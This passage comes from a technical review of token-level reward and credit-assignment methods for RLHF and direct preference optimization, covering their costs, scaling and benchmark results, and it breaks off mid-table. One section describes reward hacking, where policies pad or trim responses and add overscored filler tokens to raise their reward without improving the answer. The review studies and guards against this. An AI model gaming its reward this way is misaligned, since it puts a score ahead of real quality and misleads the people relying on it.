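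Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of responses, which would have led to the wrong choice in the Q-RM experiments by Chen and colleagues. The outcome reward model and the DPO model were more accurate than Q-RM on 787 pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems. But after PPO, the policies trained with them solved 66.3% and 68.7% of problems, compared with 72.2% for the policy trained with Q-RM.

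Accuracy on preference pairs depends only on each response's total score, so a reward model can rank pairs correctly even if its token-level rewards are wrong. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models ranked single tokens and found large differences, even between models from the same developer. Yet most of these models were among the top 20 on RewardBench, a leaderboard for judging whole responses.

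The test pairs may also have been unrepresentative, since a reward model that is accurate on other models' solutions may be less accurate on the policy's own text. The training algorithm probably also explains part of the 6-point gap between Q-RM and the outcome reward model, because the policy trained with the outcome reward model solved 69.0% of the problems under RLOO.

### How policies exploit token rewards

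A reward on every token gives the policy a new way to raise its total reward without improving the response. The TLCR paper showed this by training with only positive or only negative rewards. Responses grew longer when all rewards were positive, because each additional token could only raise the total, and shorter when all were negative, because each additional token could only lower it. In both cases the policy moved far from its starting model and its text became less natural.

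Using both positive and negative rewards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the discriminator scores harmless words slightly too high, giving them an average reward of 0.05 each. Adding 200 of them raises the total by 10 points, while changing "90" to "100" raises it by only 1.6. Exploiting an error too small to notice on any single token can therefore become the easiest way to raise the total, unless the KL penalty or another reward prevents it.

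Summing the rewards for reasoning steps can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Suppose each sound step earns 0.5 and each wrong step earns −1. A correct solution with two steps has a sum of 1, while a wrong solution with one wrong step and five sound ones has a sum of 1.5. Zhang describes PURE, a 2025 method that uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum. The minimum is 0.5 for the correct solution and −1 for the wrong one, and adding sound steps doesn't change either value.

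But the minimum is more vulnerable to false alarms. If a reward model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it will flag at least one step in 63% of correct solutions with 100 steps. Since AI annotators tend to mark too many errors, PURE's remedy may work less well with them than with a carefully trained reward model.

### Limiting the effect of wrong rewards

Methods can also be designed to tolerate errors, as TLCR does with continuous scores. The researchers compared these with fixed scores of +1 or −1 when the discriminator is at least 60% confident and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator gives a token a 61% chance of being positive, the fixed version gives it +1, while the continuous version gives it 0.22.

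On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the policy trained on continuous scores received 5.04, compared with 4.89 for the policy trained on fixed scores and 4.68 for ordinary PPO. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the continuous-score policy's answers to the fixed-score policy's in 61% of comparisons. The continuous-score policy also did almost as well as ordinary PPO on the whole-response reward that PPO was maximizing, with 4.13 against 4.28, while the fixed-score policy reached only 3.04. Continuous scores help when the discriminator's predictions are uncertain, but they don't help when it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence.

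RELC relies on small weights to limit the effect of the critic's mistakes. If each mark is worth 0.2 points, as in its sentiment task, mistaken marks would have to affect more than 15 tokens to reverse the correct boiling-water answer's 3-point lead over the wrong one. The two answers together have only 12 words, but in a 500-token response, 15 tokens are just 3% of the text. Random mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias, such as penalizing every cautious phrase, would add up.

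In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues make the token rewards in each sentence add up to the sentence's reward. A mistake in assigning credit can then move reward from one word to another but can't change the total. This protects against padding within a sentence, though a decisive word can still receive too little credit.

T-REG uses token rewards only as weak supervision alongside whole-response preferences, but their quality still matters. In an experiment with Llama 3 8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 40.3% to 36.9% when Zhou and colleagues replaced the rewards from prompting with rewards from a DPO model. That removed most of T-REG's advantage over ordinary DPO, which scored 35.9% without token rewards, though both versions of T-REG still did better.

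## What token-level credit costs and how the cost grows

Token rewards can take almost no compute to produce, or hundreds of times as much as generating the response itself. The amount depends on how often a method has to rerun a model, how large that model is, and whether the number of runs grows with the response's length.

### Costs method by method

Ordinary PPO already passes every rollout through the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The table lists what each method adds.

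| Method | Extra work before training | Extra work for each rollout |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, RED | None | Almost none, because the scoring pass also yields the token credits |
| TLCR | One annotator call per preference pair | None, because the discriminator takes the reward model's place |
| RTO | Training a DPO model | One pass through the DPO model |
| RELC | Writing a prompt with a few examples | One call to the critic |
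| SCAR | None | Many passes through the reward model |
| VinePPO | None | *K* sampled continuations at each point measured, but no value function |

RTO needs a DPO model as well as a reward model, but Zhong and colleagues describe its total resource use as comparable to that of standard RLHF because its reward model and value function can be small. With three 8-billion-parameter models, a 1-billion-parameter reward model and an equally small value function, RTO holds 26 billion parameters in memory, compared with 32 billion for PPO with four 8-billion-parameter models. The saving comes from the two smaller models, which PPO could also use, reducing its total to 18 billion.

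The size of the scoring model can matter more than the number of models. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter Q-RM with a 3-billion-parameter policy. At two bytes per parameter, the reward model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the policy's 6 gigabytes. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Scoring one token with the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 140 billion operations. Everything else PPO does with that token takes about 54 billion, assuming a 3-billion-parameter value function and a single update per rollout, so scoring would account for more than 70% of the computation.

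The outcome reward model in the same experiment also needed this much compute, because it started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Token rewards from DPO would need even more at that size, since they require a pass through the trained model and another through its reference model.

### A worked bill

*TLCR* gives enough detail to estimate its annotation cost. Its dataset has 112,000 preference pairs, and 40% of them were used to train the reward model, so GPT-4 had to revise about 44,800 rejected responses. Each prompt and response together had at most 512 tokens.

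Suppose the instructions take 300 tokens, the prompt 200, and each of the two responses 250. For every pair, the annotator reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 250-token revision and 100 tokens of reasons. Over the whole dataset, it reads 45 million tokens and writes 16 million. Prices differ widely between models, but at an illustrative 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written, the total is about 250 dollars. At ten times those prices, it would be about 2,500 dollars.

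The alternative is to annotate every rollout during training. TLCR's reinforcement learning stage made one pass over another 40% of the dataset. At one rollout per prompt, that would again be 44,800 annotations, so a single run would cost the same. RELC, which does call its critic during training, used 30,000 training samples for summarization, so it needed fewer calls if it sampled one summary for each.

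The difference appears when researchers train more than once. TLCR's labels can be reused, but a new run produces new rollouts. The researchers repeated every experiment with three random seeds, and algorithms such as GRPO sample many rollouts per prompt. With the same assumptions as before, the bills are:

| What the annotator labels | Calls | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The preference pairs, once | 44,800 | 250 |
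| Every rollout, one run | 44,800 | 250 |
| Every rollout, three runs | 134,400 | 740 |
| Every rollout, one run with 16 rollouts per prompt | 716,800 | 3,900 |

Labeling during training also takes time. Cao and colleagues warn that calling a critic over an API can slow training down. If a run processes 32 rollouts at a time and waits 10 seconds for each batch's annotations, the waiting adds almost four hours over 44,800 rollouts. Labels made in advance avoid this delay, but they describe earlier responses. *TLCR* acknowledges that its fixed dataset may not match what the policy writes later in training.

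Annotation is affordable either way for responses of a few hundred tokens, but it costs much more for long agent runs. In one setup that Zhang cites for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software projects, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At the illustrative prices, a critic that reads such a run and lists the good and bad parts in 1,000 tokens costs about $0.27. An annotator that rewrites the run in full costs about $1.57, mostly for copying text that was already fine. For 44,800 runs, the totals are about $12,000 and $70,000. A rewriter could avoid most of the difference by returning only its edits.

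These amounts of compute are large, but generating the runs also takes a lot. A critic the same size as the policy that processes each transcript once uses less compute than the policy used to generate it. The critic's share of the total compute therefore stays roughly constant as runs get longer, while for some other methods the share grows.

### Growth with length

T-REG needs two forward passes to score a response, because it compares the token probabilities under two different prompts. Doubling the response's length roughly doubles the number of tokens the model has to process. (The work per token also rises somewhat in very long texts, because each token attends to all the earlier ones.)

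Sampling continuations grows faster. If a method samples *K* continuations at each of *S* evenly spaced points in a response of *L* tokens, the average continuation has about *L*/2 tokens. The policy therefore has to write about

$$K \times S \times \frac{L}{2}$$

extra tokens, or *KS*/2 times the length of the original response. If the method samples at every token, *S* equals *L*, and the cost grows with the square of the length.

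Exact Shapley values require even more computation, with 2<sup>*n*</sup> scores for *n* parts. SCAR's Owen values reduce the number of scores to one quadratic in *n*, but for each score the reward model must process a text of up to *L* tokens. If the parts have a fixed size, such as a sentence, doubling the text's length quadruples the number of scores and doubles the tokens processed for each, so the total number of tokens processed grows eightfold.

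The next table shows how many tokens a model has to read or write to assign credit within one response. It compares a 500-token response of 25 sentences with the SWE-bench run of 131,000 tokens and 64 turns. The figures are based on *K* = 9 and the assumption that SCAR needs exactly *n*<sup>2</sup> scores.

| Method | 500 tokens, 25 sentences | 131,000 tokens, 64 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two forward passes | 1,000 | 262,000 |
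| Continuations from each sentence or turn | 56,000 | 38 million |
| Continuations from each token | 1.1 million | 77 billion |
| Owen values for sentences or turns | 310,000 | 540 million |
| Exact Shapley values for sentences or turns | 17 billion | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Generating a token usually costs more than reading one, so the cost per token differs between rows. But the rows differ far more in token count than in price per token.

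Continuation sampling takes less compute when credit is assigned to larger units. One credit per turn takes 288 times as much compute as the agent run itself, while one credit per token takes almost 590,000 times as much. But a turn can contain thousands of tokens, and a single credit for the turn doesn't identify which of them mattered.

Agents also have to restore their environment before they can continue from an earlier point. Zhang notes that resetting a software container or browser session can take from seconds to minutes. Sampling nine continuations at each of 64 turns requires 576 resets. At 30 seconds each, the resets take nearly five hours for one run, unless many copies of the environment run in parallel. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

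Researchers working on agents have therefore looked for ways to avoid sampling from every turn. AgentPRM trains a value function and, according to Zhang, reports eight times better sample efficiency than with labels from sampled continuations. CARL concentrates training on actions where the policy is uncertain and matched its full-update baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. Zhang cautions that CARL may not reduce rollouts by a similar amount, and rollouts can take more resources than updates when training agents.

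### Whether token rewards pay for themselves

A method that uses more compute per rollout can still use less overall if the policy learns from fewer rollouts. The most direct test is RELC's detoxification experiment, in which Cao and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both policy and critic and plotted the policy's performance against the total number of arithmetic operations in training. RELC did better than PPO for the same amount of computation, including the critic's computation.

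Detoxification uses short continuations (at most 20 tokens in the GPT-2 evaluation), which is unfavorable to RELC because the critic has to reread its instructions and worked examples for every rollout. With longer responses, this rereading would be a smaller share of the computation. But detoxification also makes the critic's job easier, since an insult is easy to find in a short text. A critic that has to check a long argument may need to write a long argument of its own, and its marks may still be less accurate.

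SCAR's results depend on the unit that receives credit. When Cao and colleagues plotted reward against GPU hours on Reddit summaries, SCAR with one credit per token lagged behind ABC. With one credit per phrase, it achieved higher rewards than all the baselines in the same time, though the plot shows only one run of each method. Better credit can evidently make up for the time needed to compute a moderate number of extra scores, but the token-level version needed too much computation for each rollout.

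Zhong and colleagues trained with different fractions of their dataset and reported that RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. If each prompt leads to one rollout, RTO would also need about an eighth of the rollouts, which would save much more compute than an extra forward pass per rollout adds. Training the DPO model takes additional compute but no rollouts.

The eightfold figure probably overstates RTO's advantage. Zhong and colleagues also report that PPO stopped improving early, so much of its data added little. A fairer comparison would count only the data PPO needed to get close to its final level. RTO's continued improvement is stronger evidence in its favor, because more data would not have let PPO catch up.

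Chen and colleagues report that with Q-RM, the policy converged in about a twelfth as many training steps as with the outcome reward model on GSM8K, and in about an eleventh as many as with a step-level reward model on MATH. Steps are normally a poor measure of computation, but Q-RM and the outcome reward model are the same size and each process a rollout once, so fewer steps should mean a similar saving in computation in that comparison. The figures don't show whether a 70-billion-parameter scorer is worth using for a 3-billion-parameter policy, since a smaller scorer would leave computation for many more rollouts.

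Yang and colleagues, who learn token scores from rankings of whole responses, reduced compute by 25–30% by retraining their reward model only during the first half of policy training. The reduction is relative to their own method without this change, not to training without token rewards.

Comparisons across the field are harder because many papers don't hold the budget fixed. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited, 19 compared methods with the same model, data and budget, while 21 matched these only in part. Half of the papers gave a number for the extra cost of credit assignment, 12 described it only in words, and six didn't report it. Where budgets differ, extra computation may explain part of the improvement.

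A fixed compute budget could also go toward more rollouts with a single score each. Zhang found no systematic study of which is better, and conjectures that finer credit becomes worth the extra compute as responses get longer. This is plausible for methods such as RED or a critic that marks spans, whose compute grows in proportion to length. It is less plausible for continuation sampling. With the compute needed to credit all 64 turns of one SWE-bench run, the policy could generate 288 more complete runs. Each would provide an independent outcome, and some would show what happens after a different early decision.

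### When the policy outgrows its annotator

When the policy starts to write text unlike the old examples, developers can pay for new labels, but spending more won't make those labels correct if the annotator doesn't recognize the mistakes. A fixed critic such as RELC's may fail in this way as the policy keeps improving.

Suppose the question is now "At what temperature does water boil 2,000 meters above sea level?" The correct answer is about 93 degrees Celsius. An annotator that knows only the sea-level figure would mark "93" as an error and change it to "100". If the policy has learned about altitude, training on that label would make the policy worse.

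An annotator can become less useful even if its own accuracy stays the same. Imagine one that finds half of all errors, but also marks an error in 10% of correct responses. As the policy improves, there are fewer real errors to find and more correct responses to mark by mistake:

| Responses with an error | Share of the annotator's marks that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 2% | 9% |

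In the last row, ten out of eleven penalties go to correct responses. A false alarm rate of 10% is also optimistic, since GPT-6 had a rate of 83% on the onPanda benchmark.

Paying for several judgments of each response helps only if the false alarms are random. If the annotator judged each response three times and the majority decided, independent false alarms would fall from 10% to 2.8% of correct responses, and the share of marks that are right would rise from 36% to 66% in the middle row of the table. But an annotator that applies the false rule that water always boils at 100 degrees would make the same wrong judgment all three times.

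RELC's tests with Llama 2 7B as both annotator and policy showed that the annotator doesn't have to be more capable than the policy. A model that improves at writing may also improve at criticism, which favors training the critic along with the policy, as Cao and colleagues propose. *TLCR* similarly suggests updating the reward model and the policy in turns. However, a model that judges its own work can miss the kinds of errors it tends to make, and Zhang warns that it may systematically overrate its own steps.

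Extra information, such as the preferred response that GPT-4 sees in TLCR, can also help a weaker annotator. SWEET-RL, a method for agents that Zhang describes, gives its critic the correct answer and the complete run, which the policy doesn't have when it acts. An annotator that can read "93 degrees" in a reference answer doesn't need to know how altitude affects boiling. This works best when the question has a definite answer. For an essay or advice, a strong policy may write something better than the reference, and the annotator could then mark the improvements as departures from it.

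Sampling continuations avoids the problem when a program can check the final result, because nobody has to judge the intermediate steps. More sophisticated reasoning doesn't by itself make the checker less reliable. But the compute required rises steeply with response length, and the method loses its advantage when the final score comes from a reward model, because a policy can also become too capable for the reward model to judge reliably.

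## Token-level credit inside direct preference optimization

Direct alignment avoids most of these costs, but it has no reinforcement learning step that could use token rewards, so researchers have to build them into the loss. Let

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

be the log-ratio of one token. The DPO loss and its gradient are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big(\sum_t \ell_t^w - \sum_t \ell_t^l\Big)$$

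$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\Big]$$

The factor σ(−*m*) is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Every token has the same coefficient, so DPO penalizes "degrees" after "90" along with the number. Methods can add token-level credit through an extra term alongside this loss, a weight on each log-ratio, or a different model of preferences.

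### An extra term beside the loss

T-REG, short for token-level reward regularization, gets its token rewards from the reference model without further training. Zhou and colleagues show the model a question and an answer and ask it to rewrite the answer. One prompt asks for a better version and the other for a worse one, in helpfulness, correctness, coherence or verbosity. The model doesn't actually write anything. The researchers feed it the existing answer as if it were the rewrite and record the probability of each token under both prompts. The reward is

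$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5$$

which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose "90" has a probability of 0.2 under the "better" prompt, because a good rewrite would correct it, and 0.8 under the "worse" prompt. The log-ratio is −1.39, its sigmoid is 0.2, and the reward is −0.3. A word that is equally likely under both prompts, such as "degrees", gets 0.

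These rewards enter the loss as weights on the log probabilities of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(y) = -\beta \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(y_l)\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. They call the factor σ(−*m*) the sequence weight and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

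On its own, the extra term would make tokens with negative rewards less likely wherever they appear, but its effect is milder when its gradient is added to DPO's. DPO gives every token a coefficient of 1. T-REG changes this to 1 + α*r̂*<sub>*t*</sub> for tokens in the preferred response and 1 − α*r̂*<sub>*t*</sub> for tokens in the rejected response. With α at 0.5, the coefficient for "90" is 1.15, so training pushes it down 15% harder than DPO would. All coefficients stay between 0.75 and 1.25, so T-REG never reverses the direction in which DPO pushes a token, which limits the damage from a wrong reward. However, "degrees" after "90" still gets the full DPO penalty.

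Zhou and colleagues tested variants of the method on Llama 3 8B. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |
| T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| T-REG without the sequence weight | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| T-REG with rewards from a DPO model | 49.8 | 36.9 |
| DPO plus imitation of the whole preferred response | 46.0 | 32.7 |

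The gain on Arena-Hard disappears without the sequence weight, and the coefficients above suggest why. Once the margin *m* reaches 3, DPO's push on each token has shrunk to 0.05 (in units of β), but an unweighted regularizer still pushes the token "90" with a strength of 0.15. The automatic rewards then outweigh the human preference and can override it where the two disagree. The token rewards therefore seem to help by redistributing the preference signal among tokens, not by adding a second source of supervision.

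The source of the rewards also mattered on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval, rewards from a DPO model kept most of the gain. None of the variants shuffled the rewards among the tokens of a response, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain depends on assigning each reward to the right token.

### Weights on the log-ratios

Other methods put a weight on each token directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t w_t^w\, \ell_t^w - \beta \sum_t w_t^l\, \ell_t^l\Big)$$

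With every weight at 1, this is DPO. The weights affect both the push on each token and the margin inside the sigmoid.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, start from an imaginary dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, so that no token deserves more attention than another. They treat real preference data as a biased sample from it, and correct the bias with importance sampling, a standard way to reweight data. This leads to weights that depend exponentially on a token's reward. They estimate the reward by comparing two language models, π<sup>+</sup>, which favors good tokens, and π<sup>−</sup>, which favors bad ones:

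$$\hat r_t = \log \pi^+(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^-(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t = e^{\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(\hat r_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, μ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, and the clamp keeps the estimated reward between −0.5 and 1.5. The weights vary much more than T-REG's coefficients. The table uses the same probabilities for both methods and sets α to 0.5 for T-REG.

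| | "100" in the preferred answer | "90" in the rejected answer | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the better model or prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 | same as below |
| Probability under the worse model or prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | same as above |
| T-REG coefficient | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1 |
| TIS-DPO weight | 3 | 1.65 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to get the two models. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model opposite prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second trains two auxiliary models by fine-tuning one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones. The third also trains two auxiliary models, one with DPO and the other with DPO on swapped labels.

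For Mistral 7B trained on safety preferences, an automatic classifier judged 81.2% of responses safe after ordinary DPO. With TIS-DPO it was 80.1% with prompts, 93.6% with fine-tuned models and 98.7% with DPO models. (For Llama 2, the reported results for prompted weights match those of another method, TDPO, on all eight automatic measures, so they may be a copying error.)

The poor result for prompts seems to contradict T-REG, which also relies on opposite prompts. One possible explanation is that a model's probabilities are a better guide to the quality of its own text than to the quality of text from other sources. In a further experiment, where Llama 2 generated the training responses itself, prompted weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% with DPO to 68.3%, though DPO-based weights still reached 81.3%. T-REG's main experiments also use responses sampled from the reference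 model, which then scores them.

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with equal or random weights in place of the estimated ones. The DPO-based weights gave 96.7% safe responses, equal weights 74.9%, and random weights 21%. This is strong evidence that the estimates contain useful information. However, the random control is unusually harsh. The paper describes the random weights as random numbers between the two clamp limits. If so, a quarter of them were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction.

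Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take the weights from a single DPO model, which they train first and then freeze. They use its log-ratio reward $\hat r_t$, the quantity that RTO gives to PPO:

$$w_t^w = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t^l = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_t$$

These are the same expressions as T-REG's coefficients, but the reward comes from a different source. Because the weights are assumed to be positive, a weight below 1 on a bad token in the preferred response still leads the loss to raise that token's probability, only less strongly. The paper instead describes such a weight as gradually lowering the probability.

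With token weights, the normalizing term no longer cancels as it does in DPO. Zhu and colleagues drop it from their derivation because it doesn't depend on the policy being trained. This doesn't change the ranking of policies on a single pair, but the dropped constant differs between pairs, so across a dataset dropping it changes how much each pair influences training and can change which policy is best.

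Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard was 40.5% with TGDPO, compared with 36.2% with DPO. T-REG had a similar gain with the same base model and similarly constructed data, but it gained little on this benchmark when its rewards were derived from DPO. TGDPO was also more stable than DPO. In another setup, where a different model ranked the training responses, Zhu and colleagues trained with each method until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's reached 43.9%.

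It is less clear that better token credit explains these results. TGDPO won 42.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with rewards from a weak DPO model, which itself won only 34.8%, and 43.9% with rewards from the stronger one. Its Arena-Hard results were the same with both. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the details of the credit hardly matter. The weights also seem too close to 1 to have such large effects. With the paper's settings (β at 0.01 and α at 0.5), a token that the DPO model has made ten times as likely gets a weight of about 1.01, so the implementation may scale the rewards differently.

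*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces OTPO, which derives token weights by comparing the two responses. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. OTPO distributes a fixed total weight over pairs of tokens, one from each response, and gives more to pairs that are closer in meaning. Tokens unrelated to anything in the other response get less. OTPO needs no separately trained reward model, and because the total weight is fixed, the weights can't simply enlarge the whole margin, as TIS-DPO's can.

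### Keeping only some of the tokens

Selection is the extreme case of weighting, in which each weight is either 1 or 0. SePO, from *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), trains an auxiliary model with DPO and scores every token with that model's log-ratios. It then keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in the preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in the rejected one. In the boiling-water pair, that is about two of the six words in each response. If the scores were accurate, SePO would keep the number, but it would also have to keep one harmless word.

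The paper suggests that token selection helps prevent overlong answers, because SePO can leave out of training the end-of-sequence token of a preferred response that stops in the wrong place. It also suggests a weakness in math and coding, which depend on a continuous chain of logic that training on scattered tokens may disrupt.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) replaces SePO's auxiliary model with the difference in log probability between the current policy and a reference model. It reports that a stronger reference model gives better scores, so the quality of the selection still depends on the reference model. *ConfPO* (2025) uses the policy's own confidence and concentrates training on tokens to which the policy gives a low probability. This needs no auxiliary model, but it could overlook a mistake to which the policy gives a high probability, such as a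 wrong "90" with a probability of 0.9.

### A preference model for each token

Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what the loss counts as a token's score. To each log-ratio it adds a forward KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the reference model and those of the policy:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = \beta\,\ell_t + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

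The loss is again −log σ of the difference between the two responses' totals. For an optimal policy, adding the new term to the log-ratio gives the token's advantage under the reference model. With the boiling-water probabilities used earlier for the log-ratio reward, the divergence at the number's position is 1.01. Adding it to the log-ratios of 0.49 and −2.51 gives 1.5 for "100" and −1.5 for "90", the same advantages as before.

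But this doesn't help identify the decisive word. Both numbers follow the same text, so the new terms are equal at that position and cancel when the loss compares the two responses. In general, the terms affect the loss only after the responses diverge. TIS-DPO includes a weighted version of the same terms, and removing them lowered its share of safe responses only from 96.7% to 95.3%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO still fit a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses and only distribute its signal differently. Their own method, TBPO, assumes a preference at every position *t*. Given the two texts so far, the next token of the preferred response should beat the next token of the rejected one. In its simplest form, the loss is

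$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_t^w + b(s_t^w) - \ell_t^l - b(s_t^l)\big]\Big)$$

where *T* is the length of the shorter response. The correction *b* accounts for the fact that one text may already be better than the other before the next token. In one version, TBPO-Q, a small added network estimates it. In the other, TBPO-A, it is the KL divergence from TDPO. The experiments use a more flexible loss function of the same quantities.

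In the boiling-water pair, the first three positions compare identical words after identical text, so they have no effect on training. The fourth compares "100" with "90", which is the right comparison. The fifth compares "degrees" with "degrees" after different numbers. TBPO-Q can attribute the difference to the preceding text without changing the probability of "degrees". In TBPO-A, the word has an advantage of zero in both answers, so the model predicts an even split, but the label still favors the correct answer. Making "degrees" less likely after "90" then reduces the loss, as in DPO.

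Comparing by position also misaligns words when responses have different lengths. If the preferred answer is "Water boils at about 100 degrees Celsius" and the rejected answer is "Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius", the method compares "about" with "90" and "100" with "degrees".

Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of these token-level probabilities. This can't be a literal model of people's choices, because the two responses' probabilities of winning don't add up to 1. Each of the three identical words contributes a factor of 0.5, so even if the other three positions each favor the correct answer with a probability of 0.95, its probability of winning is only 0.11, while the wrong answer's is almost zero. They also describe the method, more accurately, as a surrogate for whole-response preferences.

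As a training method, it performed well. Nguyen and colleagues averaged scores over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

TIS-DPO's large lead over DPO on safety shrinks to about half a point here. The two versions of TBPO are almost tied, so the choice of correction seems to matter little. TBPO's advantage could come from comparing the right tokens or from giving each position its own sigmoid. In DPO, a single token can raise the margin enough to reduce the training signal for the whole pair, while in TBPO the signal at the other positions is unaffected.

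### Weights for unreliable labels

People disagree about many pairs, and token weights may also reduce the harm from wrong labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a rule that gives less weight to tokens where the label is likely to be wrong and the gradient is large. Neither quantity is easy to obtain during training, so they use a substitute. They rank all tokens in a batch by the probability the policy gives them, express each rank as a number *F* between 0 and 1, and compare the two responses position by position:

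$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_t^l - F_t^w)}$$

A rejected token that is much more probable than its preferred counterpart suggests that the label is wrong, so the weight is lower. (An overview diagram in the paper shows the exponent with the opposite sign, but only the minus sign fits the theory.) Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it stands in for, so it is an imperfect proxy.

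The experiments use ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. Suppose "100" has a rank of 0.6 and "90" a rank of 0.2. The weight at the number is then 1.69 if the label is right and 1.33 if the labels have been swapped, so a wrong label still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but about a fifth less strongly. Because the rule relies on the policy's own ranking, a policy that wrongly ranks "90" above "100" would give less weight to the labels that could correct it.

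PORT nevertheless did well with noisy data, when 30% of the labels were reversed in AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following preferences. For Llama 2 7B, PORT won 67.6% of comparisons scored by a GPT judge, while DPO won 56.8% and the best of the other methods, which selects training data, won 64.8%. For Qwen3-4B, PORT and the data-selection method were practically tied, at 53.6% and 53.8%.

On a safety dataset, increasing the share of reversed labels from 20% to 40% lowered the share of safe responses from 45% to 38% for DPO but only from 56% to 53% for PORT. These comparisons include no other token-level method and no control that gives every token the same weight above 1. PORT's weights always lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so part of their effect is to enlarge the whole margin, much as a higher β would.

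### Simple masks

All these methods estimate something about each token in its context, but Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use a fixed list of tokens to mask. They count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give a weight of zero to every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. This removes about 50 types, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the" and "of". The masked tokens stay in the policy's input, but their log-ratios no longer count toward the preference.

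The reasoning is that frequent tokens appear in both responses and are little help in judging which is better. To test this, Saini and colleagues gave an existing reward model both full responses and fragments of them. With the full text, it agreed with human preferences 67.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 61.4% when the frequent tokens were removed, and to 56.7% when the same number of tokens was removed at random. With only the frequent tokens, it was 51.7%, close to chance.

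The method, called ADPO, gave Llama 3 8B a length-corrected win rate of 53.1% on AlpacaEval. In the same experiment, TGDPO reached 52.0%, SePO 50.7%, DPO 50.4% and TDPO 50.0%. ADPO also scored highest on Arena-Hard and with Qwen2.5-7B, though often by little more than the reported uncertainty. The comparison with TGDPO may not be fair, because the paper describes its version of TGDPO as using a KL term for each token, which is a feature of TDPO.

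A simple mask can therefore match the benchmark scores of methods that learn credit, but it doesn't locate the tokens that matter. Saini and colleagues' list of masked tokens for Qwen2.5 includes the digits 0 to 5, and this model splits numbers into digits. The mask would therefore remove all of "100" and keep only the "9" of "90", while "degrees" and "Celsius" would keep their full weight.

The result also depends heavily on the length of the list:

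| Token types masked (Llama 3 8B) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4 |
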